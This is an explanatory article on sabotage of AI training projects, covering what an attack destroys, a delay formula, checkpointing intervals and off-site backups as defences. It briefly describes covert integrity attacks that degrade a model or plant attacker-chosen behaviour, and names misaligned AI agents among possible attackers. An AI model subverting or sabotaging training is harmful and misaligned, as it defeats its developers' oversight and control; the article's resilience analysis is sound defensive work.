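# Early and late sabotage of AI training: what an attack destroys, and how checkpoints, spare capacity and project structure change the delay

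## What does an AI training project accumulate, and what can an attack take away?

Sabotage of AI training is deliberate damage to the work, files or equipment a developer uses to build an AI system. Writers on security discuss it mainly as something one state might do to slow another. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and each day builds on the days before, so an attack near the end may destroy more than one near the beginning. That depends on what the project has accumulated by then, what form it takes (a file, a building, the experience of a team), and how much of it the attacker can remove.

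### The stages of a project

A training run is one continuous process that sets a model's parameters by computing over data on many chips. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and the chips are accelerators built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs). The parameters start close to random. The training software feeds in a batch of data, measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the work accumulates and the steps must be done in order.

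The run is part of a longer project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, sets out the project's stages in order. Developers first collect, clean and filter data, which takes a lot of human labour. They also train many small models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings before they commit to a large one. The report does not list these experiments as a separate stage, but they use a good part of a developer's computing, and much of a laboratory's knowledge comes from them.

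Next comes pretraining, in which the developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, which needs less computing and more labour. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then deploy it inside the company or to customers. Later updates build on the same model without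 repeating the full pretraining.

These stages overlap. Improvements used to come mostly from larger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. So the last day of a pretraining run may fall in the middle of the project, with months of reinforcement learning still to come.

### What accumulates, and in what form

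Five kinds of thing build up as a project goes on, and they differ greatly in how easily a developer can duplicate them.

| What the project accumulates | Form | Cheap to copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and optimizer state | Files | Yes |
| Training data and code | Files | Yes, though large datasets need much more storage |
| Experimental results and know-how | Files and people | The written part only |
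| Chips and buildings | Physical | No |
| Future chip deliveries | Contracts and factories | No |

The optimizer is the part of the training software that determines how far to shift each parameter. Its state, listed in the first row, usually consists of running averages of recent shifts, which it uses to calculate the next ones. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's full state, from which training can resume. It contains the parameters, the optimizer state, and a record of how far the run has gone through its data and schedule. The parameters alone are enough to use a model, but a run that restarts without the optimizer state has to rebuild it.

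A checkpoint is small compared with the work needed to produce it. In one common arrangement, it takes 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the working copy and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimizer's records. A model with a trillion parameters then has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A developer could therefore store the results of months of work by a hundred thousand chips in several countries at once.

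A file that is easy to copy may still have no backup, or none stored somewhere safe. After Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies, but AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, Connor Martin reports in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Deploying a finished model tends to spread copies of it, because a company with many users serves them from several places. After an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model's parameters, an attack on the developer can no longer eliminate them.

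A project's know-how is partly in files, such as code, logs and experimental results. Much of the rest is in the heads of the people who watched earlier runs fail and learned what to change, and a new team picks that up slowly. An attack on a data centre leaves most of this know-how intact as long as the staff are unharmed and stay with the project, so a developer that has lost every file still knows much more than it did at the start.

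Chips and buildings are the expensive part of an AI training project. The largest data centre in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research institute Epoch AI, is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. In its entry for the site as of October 2026, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI estimates the campus's computing power at 818,000 H100-equivalents (the power of that many Nvidia H100 accelerators) and its capital cost at $39.3 billion. These are outside estimates from satellite images, permits and press reports. Epoch AI expects its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and cautions that a whole data centre does not necessarily work on one training run.

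Even with that caution, the New Carlisle site cost something like a hundred times as much as a leading model. The data, labour and computing for such a model, built from scratch, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, on the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The comparison is rough, because the site will serve many runs over several years, but it shows that a project's most expensive assets are physical. These assets are hard to duplicate, but they are not specific to the current run, so chips that survive an attack can train the next model just as well. The checkpoint holds what is specific to the run, and it is the easiest item to protect with a copy.

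The last row of the table covers things that a project has planned around but does not yet have. Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will reach 1,746,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so more than half of its planned computing power is still to come, in buildings whose foundations were only just visible in May 2026. Expansion on this scale is normal in the industry. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest sites in its *AI data centers* went from empty land to operation in under two years. A project that lost its deliveries would keep all its existing chips and files but still fall behind schedule, because it had planned on having the larger machine.

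### Three kinds of attack, by effect

An attack can stop work without permanently destroying anything the project has accumulated. The accelerators stand idle for days or weeks, and then training resumes from a recent checkpoint. The developer loses mostly time, plus the wages and financing costs that continue during the stoppage.

An attack can also destroy hardware or files. A developer that loses only files can start computing again quickly but may have to redo old work. If it loses only chips, it still has all of its old work but no hardware to continue it on. One event may cause both losses and also interrupt work. The strikes on AWS, for example, damaged the buildings, disrupted their power, and set off fire suppression systems whose water did further damage.

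Finally, an attacker can secretly spoil the result. Training continues and the developer thinks it is going well, but the model comes out weaker than it should be or with behaviour that the attacker planted. In information security, this is a loss of integrity (nobody has tampered with the systems), while stopped work is a loss of availability (systems run when people need them). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this distinction in *AI Integrity*. Companies already protect availability because outages cost them revenue, but Banerjee and Aarne think both industry and government pay too little attention to integrity.

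Banerjee and Aarne further divide attacks on integrity into "model sabotage", which degrades a model's capabilities, and "model subversion", which makes the model itself serve the attacker. Their use of "sabotage" is much narrower than the ordinary one, which also covers wrecked equipment. Model sabotage is more directly relevant to delay, and they think it is relatively straightforward to detect, because performance monitoring and capability tests would show the drop. They expect more sophisticated forms of subversion to be harder to find. A developer that discovers either one has to decide how much of its earlier work it can still trust, a problem that an open attack on a building does not create.

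Theft belongs to neither group. Copying a checkpoint takes nothing away from the project and does not delay its run. But the thief's own project may finish earlier as a result, which matters for one of the measures of loss below.

### Who would want to do it

Banerjee and Aarne write that nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents (AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) could attack the integrity of AI systems. Most of the strategic literature is about nation-states, particularly the United States and China.

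*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons why a state might sabotage a rival's project. It may fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage or build a system that nobody can control. Either fear could lead to a standing threat of sabotage that keeps all sides from advancing, as in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher are unsure whether such a situation is likely or would be stable. They add that large pretraining runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but that rivals might get no warning if a dangerous capability needed only a little post-training on an existing model.

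Policy writers have begun to treat sabotage of AI projects as a practical possibility. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes considers how competition between the United States and China would change if one of them built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), he describes an attempt to sabotage the leading state's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and treats missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes a proposal for a declared American strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion against the country's AI systems, with sanctions and diplomatic consequences among the possible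 responses.

There is less evidence that any state has tried to delay a leading AI project. Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are unlikely to put substantial resources into sabotaging AI models at present levels of capability, because they see no urgent race to AGI between the United States and China and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They expect this to change if AI becomes essential to weapons development. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) covers armed attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, but these took place in wars already under way. Ukraine's strikes of October 2026 on three data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects the Ukrainian strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race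 because Russia is far from the front of it. The attacks are good evidence that states will hit data centres, but only weak evidence that they would do so to delay a leading AI project, which is the motive discussed in the strategic literature.

### Four measures of loss

The damage from an attack can be measured in four ways, and arguments about timing often confuse them. The first is the money the developer had spent on the work before the attack. The second is replacement cost, which is what it would cost today to redo the lost work. The third is delay, which is how much later the project finishes than it would have without the attack. The fourth is whether the attack changes who finishes first.

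Suppose a training run costs $3 million a day and should take 100 days, and an attack stops it at the end of day 90. The developer has spent $270 million. If the chips still work and a checkpoint from the end of day 88 survives, the developer must redo two days of training, which costs $6 million at unchanged prices. If it takes ten days before training can resume at its old speed, the project finishes twelve days late. A rival who was five days behind would now finish first, but one who was six months behind would not.

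Now suppose the same attack on the same day also destroys the chips. The checkpoint still survives, but the developer needs a year to get equivalent machines running. The money already spent on the run is still $270 million, but the delay is now more than a year, and the developer must also pay for a new cluster. Since the $270 million is the same in both cases, it cannot measure what the attack did. The developer would have spent it whether or not anyone attacked. The attack changes how much of the resulting work is still usable and what it takes to get the rest back.

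Past spending can also be a poor guide to the cost of replacement. Methods improve, so a developer may be able to redo old work with less computation. Scarcity, however, raises the cost. Yandex's supercomputers, in the data centres that Ukraine hit, ran on Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that would be worth much less than its purchase price on an ordinary market. But Russia cannot easily obtain more of them, as Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article, so the purchase price probably understates the loss. Past spending still matters indirectly if it has used up the money needed for a second attempt.

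An insurer would measure the loss by replacement cost. A state with the fears that Barnett and Scher describe would care about how long the project is delayed and whether the delay changes the order in which projects finish. A one-year delay doesn't change the order if the nearest competitor is two years behind, while a three-week delay may be decisive in a close race. If more than two projects are competing, the one that moves into first place may not be the attacker's.

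## Does an attack cost more the later it comes?

A later attack may cost more because there is more accumulated work to destroy. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 accelerators, at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour. One day of training costs 100,000 × 24 × $2, or $4.8 million, and the whole run costs $480 million. If an attack at the end of day 10 wipes out everything the run has produced, the developer has wasted $48 million and ten days. The same attack at the end of day 90 wastes $432 million and 90 days, nine times as much of both.

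Writers on AI sabotage more often assume a loss of this kind than argue for it. The closest thing to a published case for the danger of late sabotage is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation of security at American AI laboratories. It describes a scenario that national security professionals called a real possibility. An American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks. China notices, steals what it needs, sabotages the laboratory's further work and has its own companies finish developing superintelligence. The report argues that laboratories that expect to win by moving fastest are therefore more likely to be "beaten at the last minute". The scenario rests on the judgement of unnamed interviewees, and much of the harm comes from the theft. The argument is about who finishes first, and it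 does not compare how much work an attacker could destroy early and late.

The assumption of total loss is plainer in the debate about MAIM and its threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, who doubt that the threat would stop a determined state. They argue that the state would lose about as much by halting voluntarily as by being attacked, namely "loss of the program". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, see the effect of an attack differently, pointing out that a state can rebuild its data centres and move training to other sites.

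If Wildeford and Delaney are right that an attack imposes a delay, how well the threat deters depends on how long that delay is. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes among its conditions for deterrence that the threatened harm must exceed what the other side could gain by going ahead. A state may hesitate if it expects to lose its whole programme, but it would not hesitate over a loss of six weeks.

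### Working out the delay

Let T be the planned length of the run in days, and t the day of the attack. Three more quantities describe the state of the project afterwards:

- Surviving work, s, is the number of days of completed training that the developer can still use.
- Recovery time, H, is the number of days between the attack and the moment training can resume.
- Relative speed, r, is the speed of the computing power available after the attack, as a fraction of the speed before it.

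The delay, D, is then:

D = H + (T − s)/r − (T − t)

The first two terms add up to the time the developer needs to finish the run after the attack. The developer waits H days to restart, then does the remaining training, which would have taken T − s days at the old speed and takes (T − s)/r days at the new one. Subtracting T − t, the time the run would still have needed without the attack, gives the delay. The formula is an illustration made for this text, not a published model.

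The table applies it to a 100-day run in four situations.

| What remains after the attack | H | s | r | Delay if attacked on day 10 | Delay if attacked on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines, no saved work | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 days | 90 days |
| All machines, all work saved | 0 | t | 1 | 0 days | 0 days |
| Half the computing power, no saved work | 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 140 days | 220 days |
| Half the computing power, all work saved | 30 | t | 0.5 | 120 days | 40 days |

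In the first row, which repeats the simple argument, the developer starts from nothing on the same machines, so the delay equals the number of days it had already trained. In the second row, it loses neither machines nor work and resumes at once. This is the lower limit, and a real attack would cause more delay because even a clean restart takes some time.

In the third row, the attack removes half the computing power as well as all the work. After an attack on day 10, the developer waits 30 days and then needs 200 days to do 100 days' worth of training at half speed. It finishes 230 days after the attack instead of 90, so the delay is 140 days. After an attack on day 90, it also needs 230 days, but it would otherwise have finished in 10, so the delay is 220 days.

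In the fourth row, the physical damage is the same but all completed training survives, and the early attack delays the project three times as long as the late one. After an attack on day 10, the developer has 90 days' worth of work left. This takes 180 days at half speed, so with the 30-day wait the developer needs 210 days instead of 90, a delay of 120 days. After an attack on day 90, ten days' worth of work is left. This takes 20 days at half speed, so with the 30-day wait the developer needs 50 days instead of ten, a delay of 40 days.

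### Why the order reverses

Rearranging the formula separates three causes of delay:

D = H + (t − s) + (T − s)(1/r − 1)

The delay consists of the stoppage, the completed work that the developer has to repeat, and the extra time that all remaining work, repeated or new, takes on slower machines. In the third row of the table, an attack on day 90 causes 30 days of stoppage and 90 days of repeated work, and the slower machines add another 100 days. In the fourth row, the same attack causes 30 days of stoppage and no repeated work, and the slower machines add 10 days.

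An attack that destroys accumulated work causes more delay the later it comes, because there is more work to lose. If the work survives and the developer loses only computing power, a later attack causes no extra delay and can cause considerably less, because less of the run remains to be done on the reduced machines.

If an attack destroys only part of the completed work and a fraction f survives, then s = f × t. Each day the attacker waits changes the delay by 1 − f/r days, so a later attack causes a longer delay if f is smaller than r and a shorter one if f is larger. If half the work and half the computing power survive, and recovery takes 30 days, the delay is 130 days whenever the attack comes. A developer with a recent checkpoint that the attacker can't reach has an f close to 1. One that kept its only copies at the damaged site may have an f of zero.

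If recovery time is the same for early and late attacks, it does not change the difference between their delays, but it can easily be larger than that difference. Thirty days is a short recovery time to assume for serious physical damage. Harris and Harris asked the security lead of one data centre how long it would take to get back online after a strike on a key component, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." This is one person's estimate for one site. If H were 180 days in the fourth row, the early attack would delay the project by 270 days and the late one by 190. The difference would still be 80 days, but the early attack's delay would be less than one and a half times the late one's.

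For an early attack to do more harm than a late one, the developer must also resume training with less computing power than it had before. If an attack destroys every chip but a checkpoint survives, and an equally fast set of machines is ready after a year, then r is 1 and the project finishes a year late whether the attack came on day 10 or day 90.

How likely that is depends on spare capacity. Wildeford and Delaney's point that training can move elsewhere holds only if suitable machines are free. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on protecting American data centres, finds that demand for AI computing currently exceeds supply. It also explains that a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the whole system, including the power supply, cooling and AI hardware. For the run in the example, that would mean keeping another 100,000 accelerators available. The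 report is mainly about keeping government and infrastructure services running, not training models, but the shortage affects both. A large company could still move chips from other work, such as serving its existing models, and accept the lost revenue. That would bring r closer to 1 and shrink the difference between early and late attacks.

The financial cost follows a slightly different pattern. If no work was saved, repeating the training costs $48 million after an attack on day 10 and $432 million after one on day 90, at unchanged prices. If all the work was saved, no training has to be repeated, and using half as many accelerators for twice as long costs the same in total. The developer still has to replace 50,000 chips and, if it rents the rest, pay $72 million for them to stand idle for 30 days. Neither of these costs depends on the date of the attack. Salary costs do, because staff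 are paid until the project finishes. In the fourth row of the table, the early attack adds 120 days of pay and the late one adds 40.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an attack is a single event that everyone notices, and that the developer then knows how much of its work survives. Neither assumption holds when the damage is hidden, because the developer cannot determine s until it has found the damage and decided which checkpoints to trust.

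In the formula, repeated work also takes as much computation as it did the first time. Better methods would shorten it, especially after a late attack that destroyed everything, because that leaves the most work to repeat. So the formula probably overstates the delay in the third row, particularly for day 90.

Holding r constant has a similar effect on the early attack in the fourth row. The developer trains at half speed for 180 days after that attack, which may be long enough for replacement chips to arrive, while the 20 days after the late attack probably are not. If the chips did arrive, the early attack's delay would fall below 120 days and be closer to the late attack's 40. For instance, if all the lost computing power came back 60 days after training resumed, the developer would have done 30 days' worth of work by then and would finish the remaining 60 days' worth at full speed. The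 early attack would then delay it by 60 days.

A project may also have several runs going at once, or be waiting for something other than its main run. If the building that will serve the finished model is not ready until day 120, the run can slip by 20 days without delaying the release. Finally, the formula covers only one attack. Barnett and Scher list whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question about any regime based on such threats. If an attacker could strike again whenever training resumed, no single value of H would describe the delay.

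### Why a late delay can hurt more

Two attacks that delay a project by the same number of days can do different amounts of harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of a power failure, which is particularly painful in winter. The equivalent time for an AI developer is shortly before the model is due.

One reason is that the developer has less time to catch up after a late attack. Suppose an attack stops a 100-day training run for eight days without destroying any work. If this happens on day 10, the developer resumes on day 18 and has 82 days to do 90 days' worth of training, so it needs about 10% more computing power to finish on time. If it happens on day 90, the developer resumes on day 98 and has two days to do ten days' worth. It would then need five times the computing power, which would be very hard to find at such short notice. Adding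 machines also does not always speed up a run proportionally.

Late in a training run, the developer has probably made commitments as well. It may have announced a release date, signed up customers who need the new model, or arranged for testers and post-training staff to begin. It could have changed these plans quietly after an early attack, but after a late one it has to break promises, and a customer with its own product to launch may go to a competitor and stay there.

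The effect of an attack on financing depends on whether the work survives. If it does, the developer mainly pays interest for longer on what it has already spent. At 10% a year, a 40-day delay costs about $0.5 million in interest on the $48 million spent by day 10, and about $4.7 million on the $432 million spent by day 90. Both sums are small for a project of this size. Losing all the work is much more serious. A developer that had raised $600 million would have $552 million left on day 10, enough to start again. On day 90 it would have $168 million left, and starting again would cost $480 million. Unless investors cover the difference, the developer can't restart and the delay is indefinite. The delay formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the developer can afford to continue.

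A delay matters more when a rival is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in AI between 2022 and 2025. If we treat that as a gap of 180 days between two runs, only the 220-day delay in the table, which follows a late attack with no saved work, is long enough to change who finishes first. If the rival were 100 days behind, the delays of 120 and 140 days, which both follow early attacks, would also be long enough.

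The gap in capabilities may matter more than who finishes first, though. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about MAIM, describes the gap as the important factor and says a one-week lead does not bring supremacy by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country that fully automated AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. If so, a few weeks could matter a great deal to either side. They would matter much less if progress is slower and the country behind can quickly copy each advance, which Delaney also considers possible.

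In a close race, late sabotage can do more harm than early sabotage, most clearly when the attacker also steals a checkpoint. Suppose a rival with half the leader's computing power, and no comparable run of its own, steals a checkpoint and then delays the leader's finish from day 100 to day 140. If it steals the checkpoint on day 10, the remaining 90 days of the leader's training take it 180 days, so it finishes on day 190, after the leader. If it steals the checkpoint on day 90, the remaining 10 days of training take it 20 days, so it finishes on day 110, a month before the leader. The example assumes that the rival can use the stolen file immediately. It also ignores what comes after training, when a country with fewer chips may be unable to compete even with the same model, as Delaney notes.

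## How much of a run do checkpoints save?

A developer that keeps all its completed work loses much less to a late attack than one that keeps none of it. Real projects keep some of it, and how much depends mostly on their checkpoints. Developers save these frequently because hardware in a large cluster fails every few hours or even every few minutes. Frequent checkpoints limit the loss from an ordinary failure to minutes of work, but they help against an attack only if a recent copy is somewhere the attacker can't reach.

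### What a checkpoint has to contain

The optimizer state takes up the most room in a checkpoint. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures how the model's error responds to a small change in a parameter. A run that restarts without the two averages can become unstable. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpoints smaller, warns of large spikes or noisy updates.

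The rest of a checkpoint is tiny compared with the parameters. The step count records the run's place in its schedule, which changes the size of the parameter updates as training goes on. The position in the training data prevents the resumed run from skipping or repeating batches. Without the states of the random-number generators, a run could still produce an equally good model, but the developer could no longer repeat a stretch of training and expect identical results. *Goku* (2025), a report on video-generation models, describes such repeatability as useful for debugging problems, including those that malicious attacks cause. Reinforcement learning adds a few items, such as the run's place in its store of earlier model outputs, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes in its list of what to save.

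The 14 bytes per parameter given earlier break down as follows in the arrangement that Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, describe:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameters (16-bit) | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Precise copy of the parameters (32-bit) | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
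| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Total | 14 | 14 terabytes |

Training needs the precise copy because many of the shifts are too small to change a 16-bit number. Using the model requires only the first row, a seventh of the total.

Each accelerator holds and saves a small part of this state, so thousands of them write at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a storage system that could take in 2 terabytes a second for long periods. At that speed, a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes seven seconds to save.

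### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure but increases the time spent writing checkpoints. The best interval between checkpoints depends on C, the time training stops to write a checkpoint, and M, the mean time between failures.

Call the interval τ. Writing takes up a share C/τ of the developer's time. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, τ/2. This happens once in every period M, which makes the share of time lost to repeated work τ/(2M). Together the two losses are:

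C/τ + τ/(2M)

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

−C/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0

Solving for τ gives the Young–Daly rule:

τ = √(2CM)

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2C/M). Restart time after a failure also adds to the loss, but it does not depend on τ, so it drops out of the derivative.

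John Young published the rule in 1974, and John Daly later refined it to include recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains. The refinements usually make little difference. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version that maximises the share of time spent on useful work. With a failure every hour, a one-second save and a four-minute recovery, the best interval rises from 1.41 minutes to 1.48.

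Meta's Llama 3 report has the best-known figures for M. During 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and automated systems handled the rest. If each checkpoint had stopped training for one minute, the best interval between checkpoints would have been √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

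More chips mean more failures, and if the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 30 minutes. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets the same interval for 96,000 GPUs by scaling up Meta's figures. The table applies the rule to both clusters, under two assumptions about how long each save stops training.

| Chips | Time between failures | Stop for each save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
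|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 second | 1 minute | 3.3% |

At 100,000 chips, a developer that paused training for a minute at each save would waste a quarter of its computing power, not counting restarts. So developers have worked hard to shorten the pause.

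### How developers recover from failures

The main technique is asynchronous checkpointing. The accelerators copy their state into their host machines' ordinary memory and resume training while a background process writes the copy to permanent storage. The whole save may still take several minutes, as Saxena and colleagues note, but training typically stops for only a few seconds.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, goes further and saves at every training step. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses idle moments on the network to copy each machine's part of the state to another machine's memory. This slows training by less than 0.9%. If a machine fails, a standby takes its place and the run resumes from the copies in memory rather than from distant storage. Once the system had located the fault, recovery took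 93 seconds on average for the most common type of error and 10 seconds for faulty GPU memory. Invalid numbers in the calculations took 71 minutes on average, because their source is hard to find.

With saves this frequent, the restart becomes the bigger source of delay. Every GPU has to reconnect to the others, and in Meta's tests this step grew from 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds on 98,000. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts full recovery on a cluster of that size at up to ten minutes and estimates that a failure would occur every 18 minutes. If each recovery took the full ten minutes, only eight minutes in every 18 would be left for training.

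That estimate may be too pessimistic. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta saw 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers. If the rate per server stayed the same and each server held eight GPUs, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would leave about 80% of the time for training. But Lee and colleagues project a failure every five minutes at 600,000 GPUs, with restarts that may take more than an hour. A run like that would hardly progress, even with very good checkpoints.

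One way to reduce the delay is to avoid restarting the whole cluster. Meta divides its machines into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. The groups train on different data and regularly combine their results. When a chip fails, only its group goes offline, and it later copies the current state from a group that kept training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar approach at Google. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour, but the system dropped the affected chips and continued at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

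| Run or test | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, restarting every chip | About 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, restarting one group | About 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

These are the developers' own figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. Google's 93.4% is the share of time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or work that engineers later rolled back, so about 89% of the time went to new training. Independent comparisons are scarce. *FailBench* (2026) tests eight methods of fault tolerance on the same machines, but its cluster has only eight GPUs. It found no earlier published study that had compared methods of different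 designs in this way.

Still, an ordinary failure clearly destroys little completed work. In the 100-day example, where training costs $4.8 million a day, losing ten minutes of work costs about $33,000.

### Copies that one attack can destroy together

These systems work so well partly because ordinary failures are independent. A chip in one machine rarely fails at the same time as a chip in the machine that holds its backup. Wan and colleagues give a cluster of 1,024 machines four standbys because simultaneous failures of several machines are "extremely rare". That assumption fails in an attack, because the attacker can target many machines at once, including the backups.

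Some designers deliberately accept this weakness. In the system that Han and colleagues propose, each machine sends frequent copies to a neighbour in the same rack. A neighbour in another rack would be safer, but copying would be slower, and whole racks seldom fail. If a rack does fail, every copy in its memory is lost, and the run must go back to an older checkpoint in permanent storage.

The next table extends their reasoning from broken machines to attacks. "No" means that the developer can't count on the copy surviving.

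| Where the copy is | One machine fails | A rack loses power | The building is destroyed | An intruder controls the administrators' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same machine | No | No | No | No |
| Memory of a neighbour in the rack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Permanent storage in the same building | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Another site, same accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another site, offline or under separate accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

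Papers on checkpointing often call permanent storage "remote", mainly meaning that the chips reach it over a network. Han and colleagues' examples include Amazon's S3 storage service, which may be far away, and the file systems Lustre and Ceph, which an operator often runs in its own data centre. A copy in the next room protects against a broken rack, but a fire or missile could destroy it along with the original. Some AWS customers in the Gulf lost data for much the same reason.

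Storing a copy off-site does not help if the same people can delete every copy. Checkpointing software routinely deletes old files to save space. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for instance, suggests saving every five to ten minutes and keeping only the last three checkpoints. Anyone who controls the accounts that can delete old checkpoints could also delete the new ones, wherever they are stored. An off-site copy therefore needs its own administrators, or storage that blocks deletions for a fixed period.

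Meta's division of the run into groups gives some protection by accident. Each group has a full copy of the model and optimizer state, and Meta places different groups in different data-centre buildings, so the loss of one building would leave complete copies in the others. But the buildings are near each other, and the copies are in working memory, so a power failure across the whole campus would erase them all. Meta would then have to return to its last permanent checkpoint. It writes one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so even then it would lose little if the storage survived.

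### One copy a day at another site

Suppose the developer in the 100-day example sends one checkpoint a day to a site that the attack does not reach. If an attack then destroys everything at the training site, the developer loses half a day of work on average and a full day at most. Repeating half a day of work costs $2.4 million whether the attack comes on day 10 or day 90, compared with the earlier figures of $48 million for day 10 and $432 million for day 90.

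The copy also shortens the delay much more when the sabotage comes late. In the earlier example with half the computing power and a 30-day stoppage, it cuts the delay from 140 days to 121 after an attack on day 10, and from 220 days to 41 after one on day 90.

Such a copy needs little bandwidth or storage. Sending 14 terabytes a day takes an average of 1.3 gigabits a second, which is modest for a large data centre. At 10 gigabits a second the transfer takes about three hours, during which the developer has to rely on the previous day's copy. The newest complete copy is therefore about 15 hours old on average, which raises the expected loss to $3 million. A hundred daily copies would fill 1.4 petabytes, well under 1% of Meta's 240 petabytes of storage for Llama 3.

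The Young–Daly rule gives a rough idea of whether one off-site copy a day is enough. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the training site will be destroyed during the 100 days, or about one such event every 1,000 days. If each copy stops training for one minute, the best interval between copies is about 28 hours. The probability is invented, but the interval depends only on its square root, so if the danger were four times as great, the developer should make copies twice as often. The rule assumes that disasters strike at random. An attacker who knew the schedule could strike just before a new copy was complete, but with daily copies this would destroy only about half a day more training than a strike at a random time.

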